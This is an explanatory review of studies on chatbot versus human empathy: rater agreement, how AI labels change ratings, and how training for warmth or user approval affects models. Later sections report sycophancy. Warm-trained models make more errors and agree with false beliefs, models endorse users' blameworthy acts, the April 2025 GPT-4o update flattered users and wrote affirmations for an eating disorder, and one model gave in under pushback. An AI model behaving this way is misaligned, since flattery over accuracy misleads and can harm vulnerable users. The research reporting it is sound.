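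Asking questions before giving advice can also lower a reply's rating when raters see only that reply. *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots* reports that physicians' first replies were often a series of questions, while chatbots listed possible explanations and occasionally asked a question. A doctor who needs to know how long the pain has lasted is right to ask, but a rater who never sees the next message won't see any help that follows.

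### Positive words and familiar formulas

CAPC's *A Sentiment-Based Comparison of AI and Physician-Generated Empathic Statements in Palliative Care* summarises a study that controlled for more than most, standardising both the prompt and the length of the statements. People with cancer chose between statements about fear and anxiety over treatment, written by an AI or by physicians in palliative care, which aims to relieve the symptoms and distress of serious illness. The AI's statements were preferred by 72.4% of the patients.

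A trial record on Syfrah (2025), apparently for the same trial, describes two brief statements written independently from the same instructions. Half the surveys labeled each statement with its author. Mayo Clinic's *Patient Preferences In Empathetic Communication By AI Vs Human Authorship*, which also seems to describe this trial, limits it to adults who already attended a palliative care clinic. These patients resemble the intended readers much more than a doctor rating a stranger's post does. But if they all judged the same few statements, the result may reflect those texts more than AI and physicians in general.

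The researchers think tone may explain the preference. The AI's statements were uniformly positive and the physicians' were negative, and the emotions most closely linked to patients' preferences were trust and joy. But a reply can count as negative without being cold, because programs that measure sentiment often rely on the emotional associations of individual words. To take two invented examples, such a program would probably rate "It's frightening to wait for treatment, and you must be exhausted" as negative, although it shows that the writer has noticed how the patient feels, and the more generic "We'll face this together, with hope" as positive.

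Some patients may reasonably find hope more comforting than a description of their fear, which makes the result harder to interpret as evidence of understanding. A correlation between tone and preference also doesn't show whether changing the tone would change the preference. The researchers could test this by having physicians rewrite their statements in more hopeful language.

*When ELIZA meets therapists* (Hatch, 2025) compared ChatGPT's and human therapists' responses to scenarios from couple therapy. The study had 830 participants, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT passes Turing test for psychotherapy, study says*. Participants did only slightly better than chance at telling who had written a response. Healio (2025) reports that they generally ranked ChatGPT's responses higher on key principles of psychotherapy.

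Here too, wording may explain part of the difference in ratings. The abstract of *When ELIZA meets therapists* points to sentiment and the mix of nouns, adjectives and other parts of speech as possible explanations. The therapists also had to work without their usual context, a limitation the paper acknowledges. Couple therapists can normally ask what happened next, watch how one partner reacts while the other speaks, and draw on earlier sessions. They could do none of this with a written scenario, so they were left with a writing task, which ChatGPT is very good at.

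Models also seem to have learned a formula that readers like. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues identified ten tactics for expressing empathy, including validating a feeling and paraphrasing what the person said. They then examined 3,265 replies from six models and 1,290 from people. The models' replies were highly formulaic, tending to use the tactics in a set structure. Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that people rate models as more empathetic because they like this template.

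A formulaic reply can still have substance. Doctors learn set steps for breaking bad news, and a paraphrase has to fit what the person wrote. But someone who rates a single reply can't see that other people will get replies with the same structure. Researchers could pair each reply with a different person's message about a similar problem and have new raters judge the mismatched pairs. If the ratings barely fell, they would mostly reflect how well the replies work as general-purpose comfort.

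### Experts, lay people and models as judges

All of these results depend on raters, who may not agree on what empathy looks like. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, tested this with 200 text conversations in which one party described a problem and the other offered support. Three communication experts, a varying number of lay people and three language models answered the same questions about each conversation. The 21 questions came from four sets that researchers use to assess empathy, and each conversation had one set.

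Kumar and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ

Here *D*ₒ is the average squared difference between two raters' scores for the same conversation, and *D*ₑ is what that average would be if their scores were paired at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Because the differences are squared, a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement.

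The table gives the results for six of the questions and the median for all 21. The expert column shows the middle value of the three pairs of experts. The other columns compare the experts' median score with the lay people's and with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

| Question about the reply | Experts with each other | Experts and lay people | Experts and Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it show understanding of the person's feelings? | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
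| Would it make the person feel understood? | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Would it make the person feel cared for? | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Does it explore the person's experiences? | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Does it offer practical advice? | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Does it dismiss the person's emotions? | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Median of all 21 questions | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

The experts agreed fairly well on things they could point to in the text, such as a question or a piece of advice, but less on whether a reply showed understanding. Kumar and colleagues gave them little or no training together, and more would probably have improved their agreement.

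Lay people's scores often matched the experts' poorly. In one conversation, the supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something everyone goes through. One of four lay raters agreed, but the others thought the remark validated emotions, encouraged the person to say more, or demonstrated understanding. Kumar and colleagues suggest that lay people give credit for good intentions, while experts judge what was actually written.

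Gemini agreed with the experts about as closely as they agreed with one another on all but a few questions, including dismissiveness, where its kappa was only 0.17. That is a serious weakness in a judge of emotional support, because a reply that brushes someone off may do more harm than a bland one.

The first question in the table is the closest to the single empathy rating that most of the medical studies used, and lay people's kappa with the experts on it was only 0.15. Lay people's generosity may explain part of this low agreement, but it can't explain all of it. They gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. If their scores had the same spread as the experts' but averaged a full standard deviation higher, kappa would be two thirds of the correlation between the two groups' scores. A kappa of 0.15 would then still mean a correlation of only about 0.22.

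A comparison between chatbots and doctors can still be useful despite these problems. If raters are equally generous to both, the gap stays the same, and random disagreement averages out over hundreds of ratings. But if many raters share a preference for something other than empathy, such as length or polish, more ratings only make the biased result look more certain. A single score can't separate empathy from these other qualities. Even the experts found it hard, and their scores overlapped heavily on the set of questions that asked about empathy, relevance and fluency. Ayers and colleagues' evaluators may not have separated empathy from other qualities either, since their empathy and quality ratings of the physicians' replies tended to rise together.

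The experts may also not be the right standard. For one set of conversations, Kumar and colleagues had ratings from the people who had asked for support. On six of the nine questions, lay raters agreed with these support seekers more closely than the experts did, with a median kappa of 0.33 compared with 0.11. Kumar and colleagues warn that the lay raters and support seekers may both have been generous out of politeness. That could raise their agreement, because kappa is higher when two groups' averages are close. Still, the person who received a reply should count for more than an expert in judging whether it made them feel understood, though experts are better placed to judge whether it used good technique.

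### Equal length and equal effort

Even at equal length, a physician volunteering on Reddit may have made less effort than a paid writer would, a limit that doesn't apply to a chatbot. No study here had the same doctors write both quickly and carefully, so the best evidence comes from studies in which doctors had a clear reason to write well, and their results conflict. When palliative care physicians were asked for an empathic statement, 72.4% of patients favored the AI's statement over the physicians'. That is close to Howcroft and colleagues' pooled result, which implies a 73% chance that the AI gets the higher rating. In the intensive care study of texts about end-of-life care, physicians and the AI did almost equally well when each wrote alone.

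Matching length seems to remove around half of the chatbots' lead on Reddit, and matching effort might remove all of the rest or hardly any of it. The palliative care result makes it hard to attribute the whole lead to long replies and busy doctors. The models probably have some skill at writing supportive text. They reliably include what many readers want, and the Manchester and Durham studies found that the models' messages could improve how readers felt as well as how they rated the text.

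Writing a reply that raters find empathetic is a narrower skill than understanding a particular person, and people can learn at least some of it. In those studies, human messages also worked better when they included a specific suggestion. The physicians in the intensive care study did far better when they revised an AI's draft than when they wrote alone.

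## How knowing that a machine wrote the reply changes its effect

Most of the ratings in the medical studies came from readers who hadn't been told which replies a chatbot wrote. Someone who confides in ChatGPT knows that a machine is replying, so blind ratings can't show how the reply affects that person. To isolate the effect of knowing, researchers give the same text to two groups of readers, telling one that a person wrote it and the other that an AI did. Any difference in the average ratings must then come from what readers believe about the author.

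A fuller version of the experiment also varies the real author, so that human and AI replies each appear under both labels, making four groups. Researchers can then measure the effect of the words by comparing human and AI replies with the same label, and the effect of the label by comparing the same kind of reply under each label. They can also test whether the two effects interact, for example whether the AI label lowers ratings of AI-written replies more than ratings of human-written ones.

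### People who received a reply about their own lives

In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) ran a four-group experiment. About 500 people recorded a description of a complex situation they were dealing with, and either another participant or Microsoft's Bing Chat wrote back. The human and AI replies were typically similar in length. The researchers then told each recipient, truthfully or not, that the reply came from a person or from Bing Chat.

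*실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, a Korean course page on statistics, reanalyses the study's public data from 455 recipients. For each effect it gives a sum of squares, *SS*, which can be converted into points on the rating scale. If one half of *N* people average Δ points more than the other half, each half's average lies Δ/2 from the overall average, so

*SS* = *N*(Δ/2)², which gives Δ = 2√(*SS*/*N*)

For feeling heard, the sum of squares (*SS*) was 40.5 for the real author and 55.8 for the label. On a scale from 1 to 7, replies written by the AI scored 2√(40.5/455) ≈ 0.6 points higher than those written by humans, and replies labelled as AI scored about 0.7 points lower than those labelled as human. The calculation treats the four groups as equal in size, and the table repeats it for the other measures.

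| Recipient's rating | Effect of AI's words | Effect of AI label | AI reply labelled AI, compared with human reply labelled human |
|---|---|---|---|
| I felt heard | +0.6 | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| The reply captured what I said | +0.7 | −0.3 | +0.4 |
| The responder understood me | +0.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| I felt connected to the responder | +0.7 | −1.0 | −0.3 |

The last column shows the relevant comparison for when people know who they are talking to. Its figures have a margin of error of about 0.4, so the two kinds of reply were close to even when correctly labeled. In the university's press release (USC, 2024), Wakslak also says that the two effects essentially cancel out.

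The AI label had the largest effect on how connected recipients felt and the smallest on how accurately they thought the reply captured what they had said. Recipients can check accuracy by rereading the reply, but to feel connected they need someone to feel connected to. The label's effect hardly depended on who had actually written the reply. Being labelled as AI lowered the ratings of human-written replies about as much as it lowered those of Bing Chat's.

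The human writers were untrained and writing to strangers, so the study doesn't compare Bing Chat with a counsellor or a friend. These writers also offered more practical suggestions than Bing Chat, which mostly gave emotional support. Practical suggestions were what made readers feel better in the Manchester and Durham studies, but someone can feel better without feeling heard.

Some recipients felt uneasy when they learned that a supportive message came from an AI. USC also reports that the label had a smaller negative effect among people with a positive view of AI, which suggests that this effect could shrink as attitudes change.

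### The same text with two labels

Matan Rubin, Anat Perry and colleagues published a larger set of label experiments in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. According to Hebrew University's *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), the nine studies had more than 6,000 participants, who found the messages more empathic, supportive and authentic when they believed a person had written them.

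In the first study, 725 people described a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds for a reply. The researchers told some that another participant was writing it and others that an AI was generating it, but GPT-4 wrote every reply. Those who believed a person had written the reply rated its empathy 0.34 standard deviations higher. The study tested only the effect of the label, so it can't show whether people would have preferred a reply written by a person.

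Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated this study for a class at Stanford with a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Among the 272 people left after exclusions, the gap in empathy ratings between replies labeled as human and replies labeled as AI was 0.47 standard deviations. The gap was small and not statistically significant for cognitive empathy, but larger for affective empathy and for concern. People seem fairly willing to believe that a machine has understood them, but less willing to believe that it shares their feelings or cares. Replies labeled as AI still averaged more than 8 out of 10 for empathy overall.

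Readers may also suspect that a person used AI to help write a reply. In Rubin and colleagues' studies, the more readers thought an AI had edited a supposedly human reply, the less empathic they found it. Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection* says that these readers' positive feelings fell significantly. Zhao's results pointed the same way, but the sample was too small to show that suspicion mattered more for replies labeled human than for those labeled AI. It is also unclear whether suspicion lowers the ratings, because a reply that feels generic may make readers suspect AI.

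Reis and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* by randomly labelling medical advice as coming from a human, an AI, or a human working with an AI, with about 350 readers for each label. Compared with the human label, the AI label lowered rated empathy by 0.27 standard deviations and the joint label by 0.26, so saying that a doctor was involved barely reduced the penalty. Hospitals that have doctors correct AI drafts could therefore lose some of the warmth that the drafts add if they tell patients about the AI.

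### Outside readers and crisis responders

Chatbots kept more of their lead when readers judged replies to someone else. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) showed readers ten short accounts of good and bad experiences, each with one reply by GPT-4 and one by a person. Readers rated the replies for compassion from 1 to 5. For the first two of four experiments, the research team chose the five most compassionate of ten online participants to supply the human replies. In the other two, the human replies came from five volunteers at a Toronto crisis line.

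The second and third experiments truthfully told half the readers who had written each reply and didn't tell the rest. GPT-4's lead over the crisis responders was 0.83 points among readers who weren't told and 0.38 among those who were. The share of GPT-4 replies that readers judged better fell from 74% to 62%. In the fourth experiment, which labeled every reply truthfully, the model led by 0.50 points. Readers also rated its replies as more understanding, validating and caring, with the widest gap on caring.

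The crisis responders are trained for telephone calls, but they had only a written scenario to work from, as did the couple therapists whose answers were compared with ChatGPT's. The responders' replies scored no higher for compassion than those of the selected online participants, so either their training doesn't improve this kind of writing or the task didn't let them use it. The result is only weak evidence of how GPT-4 would do on a crisis line.

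*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) used the four-group design with outside readers and added a condition with no label. In the first experiment, 641 people rated advice to a friend facing a break-up, half of it written by people and half by GPT-4. Readers clearly preferred GPT-4's advice, and the effect of the label was too small to meet the study's strict threshold for significance. The researchers had predicted that the label alone would determine how satisfied readers were with the advice.

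| Study and main rating | Who rated | AI's lead without true labels | AI's lead with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues, feeling heard (1–7) | Recipients | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| Ovsyannikova and colleagues, selected writers (1–5) | Outside readers | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Ovsyannikova and colleagues, crisis responders (1–5) | Outside readers | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Festor and colleagues, satisfaction with advice (1–5) | Outside readers | 0.48 | 0.27 |

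Labeling replies with their true source removed about half of the AI's lead among outside readers and all of it among recipients. Outside readers are judging a piece of writing, but recipients may also care whether a person was listening.

The result also depends on what raters are asked. With true labels, GPT-4 led by 0.40 points when Festor and colleagues asked whether the author seemed to detect the friend's emotional state, but people led by 0.23 when they asked whether the author seemed to have felt something similar. Recipients in Yin and colleagues' study likewise gave truthfully labelled AI replies their highest relative score for accuracy and their lowest for connection.

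A label can only have an effect if readers notice and believe it. Festor and colleagues dropped 288 of their 931 participants for misremembering their instructions, so many readers had paid the label little attention. GPT-4 had also been told to sound human, and the researchers used only the 50 of its texts that earlier readers found most human. This may have made the AI label easier to forget or doubt. The 60-second wait in Rubin and colleagues' study probably made it easier to believe that an unseen human had written the reply.

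PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* describes an exception to this pattern. In a study of therapy transcripts, the human ones scored much higher once readers knew the true authors, overtaking the AI's on empathy, professionalism and even factual correctness. Naming the author can't change whether a statement is correct, so readers must have used the label to judge things they could have checked in the text or had no way of checking.

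### Choosing between a person and an AI

In all these experiments the researchers decided which reply people would read. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let participants choose the source. Participants imagined themselves in a painful situation, such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died in his sleep. They then picked a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI", read a reply that really came from that source, and rated it. They chose again for each new situation.

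Research assistants wrote the human replies in the first two studies. The third reused Ovsyannikova and colleagues' material, including the replies by crisis responders, and included both good and bad news. In the fourth, people described six experiences of their own and chose either a person or ChatGPT to reply to each. For each source they had chosen at least once, they later received a real reply to one of those experiences.

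| Study | People | Choices that went to a human | Mostly chose human | Mostly chose AI | AI's lead in ratings (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Online adults, imagined events | 152 | 57% | 61% | 25% | 0.89 |
| 2. Students, imagined events | 196 | 58% | 69% | 16% | 0.83 |
| 3. Students, better human replies | 195 | 62% | 72% | 11% | 0.18 |
| 4. Online adults, their own lives | 148 | 58% | 48% | 26% | 0.26 |

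The remaining participants chose each source equally often. Wenger and colleagues call the tendency to choose people while rating the AI higher the "AI empathy choice paradox". The preference for people was consistent but mild, since about four in ten choices went to the AI. Curiosity may explain some of those choices, since 20 rounds made it easy to try both sources.

In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), Cameron says that a subset of the population does want AI empathy. The second study is poor evidence for this. Suppose that every student had the same 57.8% chance of choosing a human in each of the 20 rounds. The chance of choosing a human exactly *k* times would be

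P(*k*) = C(20, *k*) × 0.578ᵏ × 0.422²⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* rounds out of 20. By luck alone, about 18% of students would then choose the AI in most rounds, 14% would split evenly and 69% would mostly choose a human. The actual figures were 16%, 14% and 69%, so there is no sign of a separate group that preferred AI. The first and fourth studies do suggest one. About a quarter of people mostly chose the AI in each, compared with 19% and 20% expected from the same calculation.

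The ratings also come only from replies that people chose to read. If people picked the AI when they expected it to do well, its average rating would be higher than if the researchers had assigned replies at random. This may help explain why recipients in the fourth study rated ChatGPT higher despite its label, while Yin and colleagues' recipients showed no clear preference. Another possible reason is that the fourth study used ChatGPT-4o, a newer model than the Bing Chat in Yin and colleagues' study.

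The third study gives some support to the idea that recipients are harder to please than observers. Ovsyannikova and colleagues' outside readers rated the AI's replies higher than the human ones by 7% to 13% of the scale's range. Wenger and colleagues' students read much the same texts, also with true labels, but they saw one reply at a time and imagined that the events had happened to them. They rated the AI's replies higher by only 3% of the range.

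Workplace Insight reports that participants in a study by Rubin and colleagues were willing to wait days or weeks for a human response when they could have had a chatbot's immediately. This is hard to explain by the quality of the writing, and suggests that people want something from a human reply besides the text.

### What a machine's empathy might lack

Anat Perry, who co-wrote the *Nature Human Behaviour* studies, argued in 2023 that AI would never convey the essence of human empathy. In her view, empathy takes effort and people have a limited supply of it, so someone who empathizes with you shows that you matter to them. A chatbot can produce the same sentence for anyone without emotional effort, so the sentence doesn't show that you matter to it.

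Michael Inzlicht, Daryl Cameron and colleagues defended AI empathy in a 2024 article, *In praise of empathic AI*. They look at empathy from the recipient's side and ask whether the person feels cared for and comforted, whatever the source. If so, AI has practical advantages. It doesn't tire or avoid distressing people, it is available where human help is scarce, and its quality is consistent. (Both camps have produced much of the evidence. Inzlicht is also an author of the crisis-responder study and, with Cameron, of the choice studies.)

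Perry's account correctly predicts that people value the same words less when they come from a machine. It fits the finding that the AI label lowers ratings of shared feeling and concern the most, and it explains why people would wait for a human reply. Her account also predicts that people will value a message less if the sender had AI help, because someone who lets an AI write their condolences has saved themselves the effort.

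But the AI label lowers more than empathy ratings. In Reis and colleagues' study, it lowered the rated reliability of medical advice by 0.28 standard deviations, almost exactly as much as it lowered rated empathy. Medical advice can be reliable even if its source feels nothing, so some of the penalty must be ordinary distrust of AI. Wenger and colleagues accept that their participants' preference for people may also reflect a general aversion to algorithms.

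The direct evidence on effort doesn't fit Perry's argument well. In all four choice studies, participants thought more effort had gone into the AI's replies than into the human ones, by 0.2 to 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Wenger and colleagues suggest that people may have answered as if the AI were human, or may perceive effort in the text without considering that writing it took the machine no effort. Perry could reply that a detailed message looks like hard work, and that her argument is about what the writer gave up, which participants weren't asked to rate.

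Perceived effort was more strongly linked to empathy ratings when the reply came from a person. In the second study, each extra point of perceived effort went with one more point of rated empathy for human replies and 0.59 points for the AI's. Cameron says in the Penn State interview that human replies catch up with the AI's as perceived effort rises. That supports part of Perry's view, though people may also assume that a reply they liked took more work.

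A cleaner test would keep the author human and vary the effort. Researchers could tell some readers that a stranger had spent 20 minutes on a message, and others that the stranger had picked it from a menu in a few seconds. If the menu description lowered ratings as much as an AI label does, effort would explain most of the AI penalty. If it lowered them much less, people would seem to value a human author for some other reason, such as a shared experience of grief or illness.

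Inzlicht and Cameron's side can point out that replies labelled as AI still have value, even though the label reduces their effect. Such replies earned high scores in Zhao's replication, and in Yin and colleagues' study they made people feel about as heard as a stranger's replies did. Ovsyannikova and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people benefited from talking about emotions for 25 minutes, whether they believed their partner was a person or a machine. Some of the benefit may come from putting a problem into words, which doesn't depend on who is reading.

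These studies almost always compare the AI with a stranger, though, so they leave out the relationships where Perry's argument is strongest. A stranger who writes a kind message for an online study is doing a paid task and has not chosen the recipient over anyone else. Cameron says he might accept a less empathetic reply from someone he knows really well. A clumsy text from a best friend could easily mean more than a fluent one from ChatGPT, but ratings of the writing would not measure that.

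Outside the laboratory, many people knowingly use AI for support. Festor and colleagues cite surveys from 2025 in which a third of people in Britain had used it for emotional support and 52% of American teenagers regularly used it as a conversation partner. These figures don't show that users prefer AI to people. Wenger suggests that AI empathy may be most valuable when no person is available, in which case the relevant comparison is with no reply. The choice studies always offered participants a human, so they don't measure how much a labelled AI reply helps someone who has nobody else to ask.

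## How training makes models sound warm and what it costs

ChatGPT usually sounds caring by default because of how its developers trained it. Some of this warmth is deliberate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) point out in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* that OpenAI trains its models to be "empathetic" and "engaging", and that companion services such as Replika design theirs for friendship and romance. But a warm style can also develop unintentionally, because post-training rewards replies that people like.

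### From preferences to a warm style

People can't rate every reply that a model writes during post-training, so developers often train a second program, called a reward model, to do it for them. The reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of replies, and gives each reply a score, *r*, that predicts these choices. The usual formula is

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

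Suppose a man writes that he shouted at his sister for arriving an hour late to their father's birthday dinner, and asks if he overreacted. Reply A tells him that his anger makes sense and that he deserved better. Reply B also says that his anger makes sense, but asks why she was late and suggests calling her. If 65% of raters choose A (an invented figure), the gap between the scores will be

*r*(A) − *r*(B) = ln(0.65/0.35) ≈ 0.62

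Developers usually also penalise the model for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. With the most common penalty, the ideal result of training is

new odds of A over B = old odds × exp((*r*(A) − *r*(B))/β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. If the model used to write A and B equally often and β is 0.2, the new odds are exp(3.1) ≈ 22 to 1, so it would now write A about 96% of the time. Real training only approximates this, but the calculation shows how a preference that a third of raters don't share can become a model's near-constant habit.

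Reply A comforts someone who was let down if the man's sister was careless, but it discourages an apology he owes her if she was taking a sick child to hospital. The raters give it the same score either way because they know only what he wrote.

Developers combine several kinds of reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several, including whether replies are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. A check for correctness can catch a wrong date or a dangerous dose, but no comparable check exists for replies about a family quarrel. People's choices are also still part of training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says the company pays crowd workers for "preference selection".

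### Five models trained to be warmer

Preference ratings may not be the only reason warmth and agreement go together. People often soften hard truths to protect a relationship, so a model that learns to write like a kind person may learn to do this too. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this by training models on warm examples, without preference ratings.

The preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) describes how researchers trained five models to sound warmer. They started with 1,617 conversations donated by users, which contained 3,667 replies from ChatGPT. GPT-4o rewrote each reply under instructions to validate the user's feelings, offer sincere reassurance and write as if to a trusted friend, while preserving every fact. The researchers then trained GPT-4o itself and four open models with between 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on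 the new replies.

The original and warm models gave free-text answers to questions on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got 4% to 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the task. The warm models' error rates were 8.6 percentage points higher on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), the team's summary, gives the example of the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models label it a hoax, but a warm one might describe coughing as "an interesting response".

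The researchers also added to each question a sentence about the user's mood, their relationship with the model or how much the answer mattered. In some versions the user also stated a wrong answer, as in "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France.

| What the user added | Warm models' extra errors, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Deference towards the model | 5.2 |
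| High or low stakes | 7.4 |
| An emotion (average of happiness, sadness and anger) | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The gap was widest for people who were sad or mistaken, who are also the people most likely to need an accurate answer from a kind source. But most of the 11 points for false beliefs are not sycophancy. The warm models made about 7 points more errors even when the user expressed no belief, so the extra tendency to agree accounts for only about 4. (The abstract gives the overall rise in errors as 10 to 30 points. That is larger than any of the four task averages, so it presumably describes particular models or conditions.)

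Any retraining can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the five on "cold" versions of the same conversations, which were direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so retraining alone doesn't explain the warm models' mistakes. Reply length doesn't explain them either, because adjusting for the warm models' shorter replies reduced the gap only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

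Four of the five warm models did about as well as before on a standard multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and only the smallest got noticeably worse, so the models hadn't simply lost their knowledge. This supports the earlier doubt about emotional intelligence tests, since a model can pick the right answer from a list and still give a worse one in conversation.

The experiment's main weakness is that it tests only one way of training models to be warm. The rewriting instructions asked for validation and reassurance, which are already close to agreement. The researchers also compared only 50 of the rewritten replies with the originals. If GPT-4o sometimes softened a correction while making it friendlier, the models would have learned to soften corrections too. Instructing three of the models to be warm, without retraining them, had smaller and less consistent effects. Ibrahim and colleagues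 don't claim that every way of making a model warm would have the same drawbacks, though they expect many developers of companion apps to use methods like theirs.

### Taking the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what they call social sycophancy, which means affirming a user's actions or self-image whether or not the affirmation is deserved. They studied this because most people who ask for personal advice don't state a false belief that could be looked up. A chatbot can flatter users even while contradicting them, for example by replying "You did what's right for you" to someone who says "I think I did something wrong".

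They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and report that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This sounds like half as often again, but it seems to be the average of three quite different results:

- On 3,027 general requests for advice, people affirmed the user's action 39% of the time and models 48 percentage points more often, or about 87%. (The paper says "48% more", but labels each model with its difference from the human rate, so points are the likelier reading.)
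- On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the models affirmed the user 51% of the time. The human rate was zero because the researchers had picked only posts that the forum judged to be in the wrong.
- On 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models affirmed the act 47% of the time. This is a plain rate and not a comparison with people.

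For the first and third sets, the percentages also leave out replies that took no clear side. The typical model took a clear side in only 885 of its 3,027 replies to requests for advice, so "87%" doesn't mean that it endorsed nearly everything users proposed. The Reddit result is the most informative of the three because, although a forum's verdict can be wrong, a good adviser probably wouldn't disagree with it half the time.

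Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans in total. In the first two, people imagined being the person at fault in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds of messages. The table shows how much the endorsing replies changed people's answers compared with the critical ones, on scales from 1 to 7.

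| | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Three quarters of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with half of those who had read an endorsement. The endorsing replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may be one reason for the difference.

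People still preferred the endorsing replies, rating them 9% to 15% higher in quality and trusting the model 6% to 9% more. In the two experiments for which Cheng and colleagues give a percentage, participants were also 13% more likely to say they would come back with similar questions. A company that measures success by ratings and repeat visits would therefore have a reason to keep the more flattering model.

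The size of the harm is uncertain, because nobody in these experiments received neutral advice or no advice. Some of the two-point difference in the first column may come from criticism making people feel worse about themselves than they otherwise would. Cheng and colleagues did try neutral replies, but found that people often read them as approval. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some participants who became surer of themselves may have been right. The experiments also measured intentions immediately after one conversation, and people who felt vindicated then may still apologise later.

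The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. Tone had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. A warm tone therefore didn't make endorsement noticeably more harmful, and criticism still worked when it was delivered warmly.

In the second experiment, some people believed that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. The AI label lowered trust and perceived quality, much as it lowers empathy ratings. But the endorsement changed people's view of the dispute about as much under either label. People who know that a machine wrote a reply may find it less comforting without being more careful about it.

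### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had already seen how user ratings can make a model more flattering. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, and OpenAI said it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* (2025) describes a test in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness for someone who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for them.

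By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong with the model. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and called the resulting replies "overly supportive but disingenuous". This fits the mechanism in the example of the angry brother but doesn't prove it. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't say how much each change had contributed.

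OpenAI's tests before the release also missed the problem. The model did well on automated tests of its behaviour, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release it measured sycophancy. The small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company released it anyway because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision, and promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user metrics look good.

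### Developers' measurements in 2026

Developers now publish some sycophancy results in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests and risks. *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026), a news report from April, explains how Anthropic measures sycophancy with Petri 2.0, its open-source tool for auditing a model's behaviour. It gives each model a single score from 1 to 10 for how often and how badly it is sycophantic, where lower is better. Opus 4.7 scored about the same as earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and noticeably better than Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20. But Anthropic's expert testers found it prone to "sycophantic agreement under pushback", meaning that it tended to give in when a user objected.

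A model can mislead people without flattering them. In the July card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports its best overall results yet on its automated audit of model behaviour, but also a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

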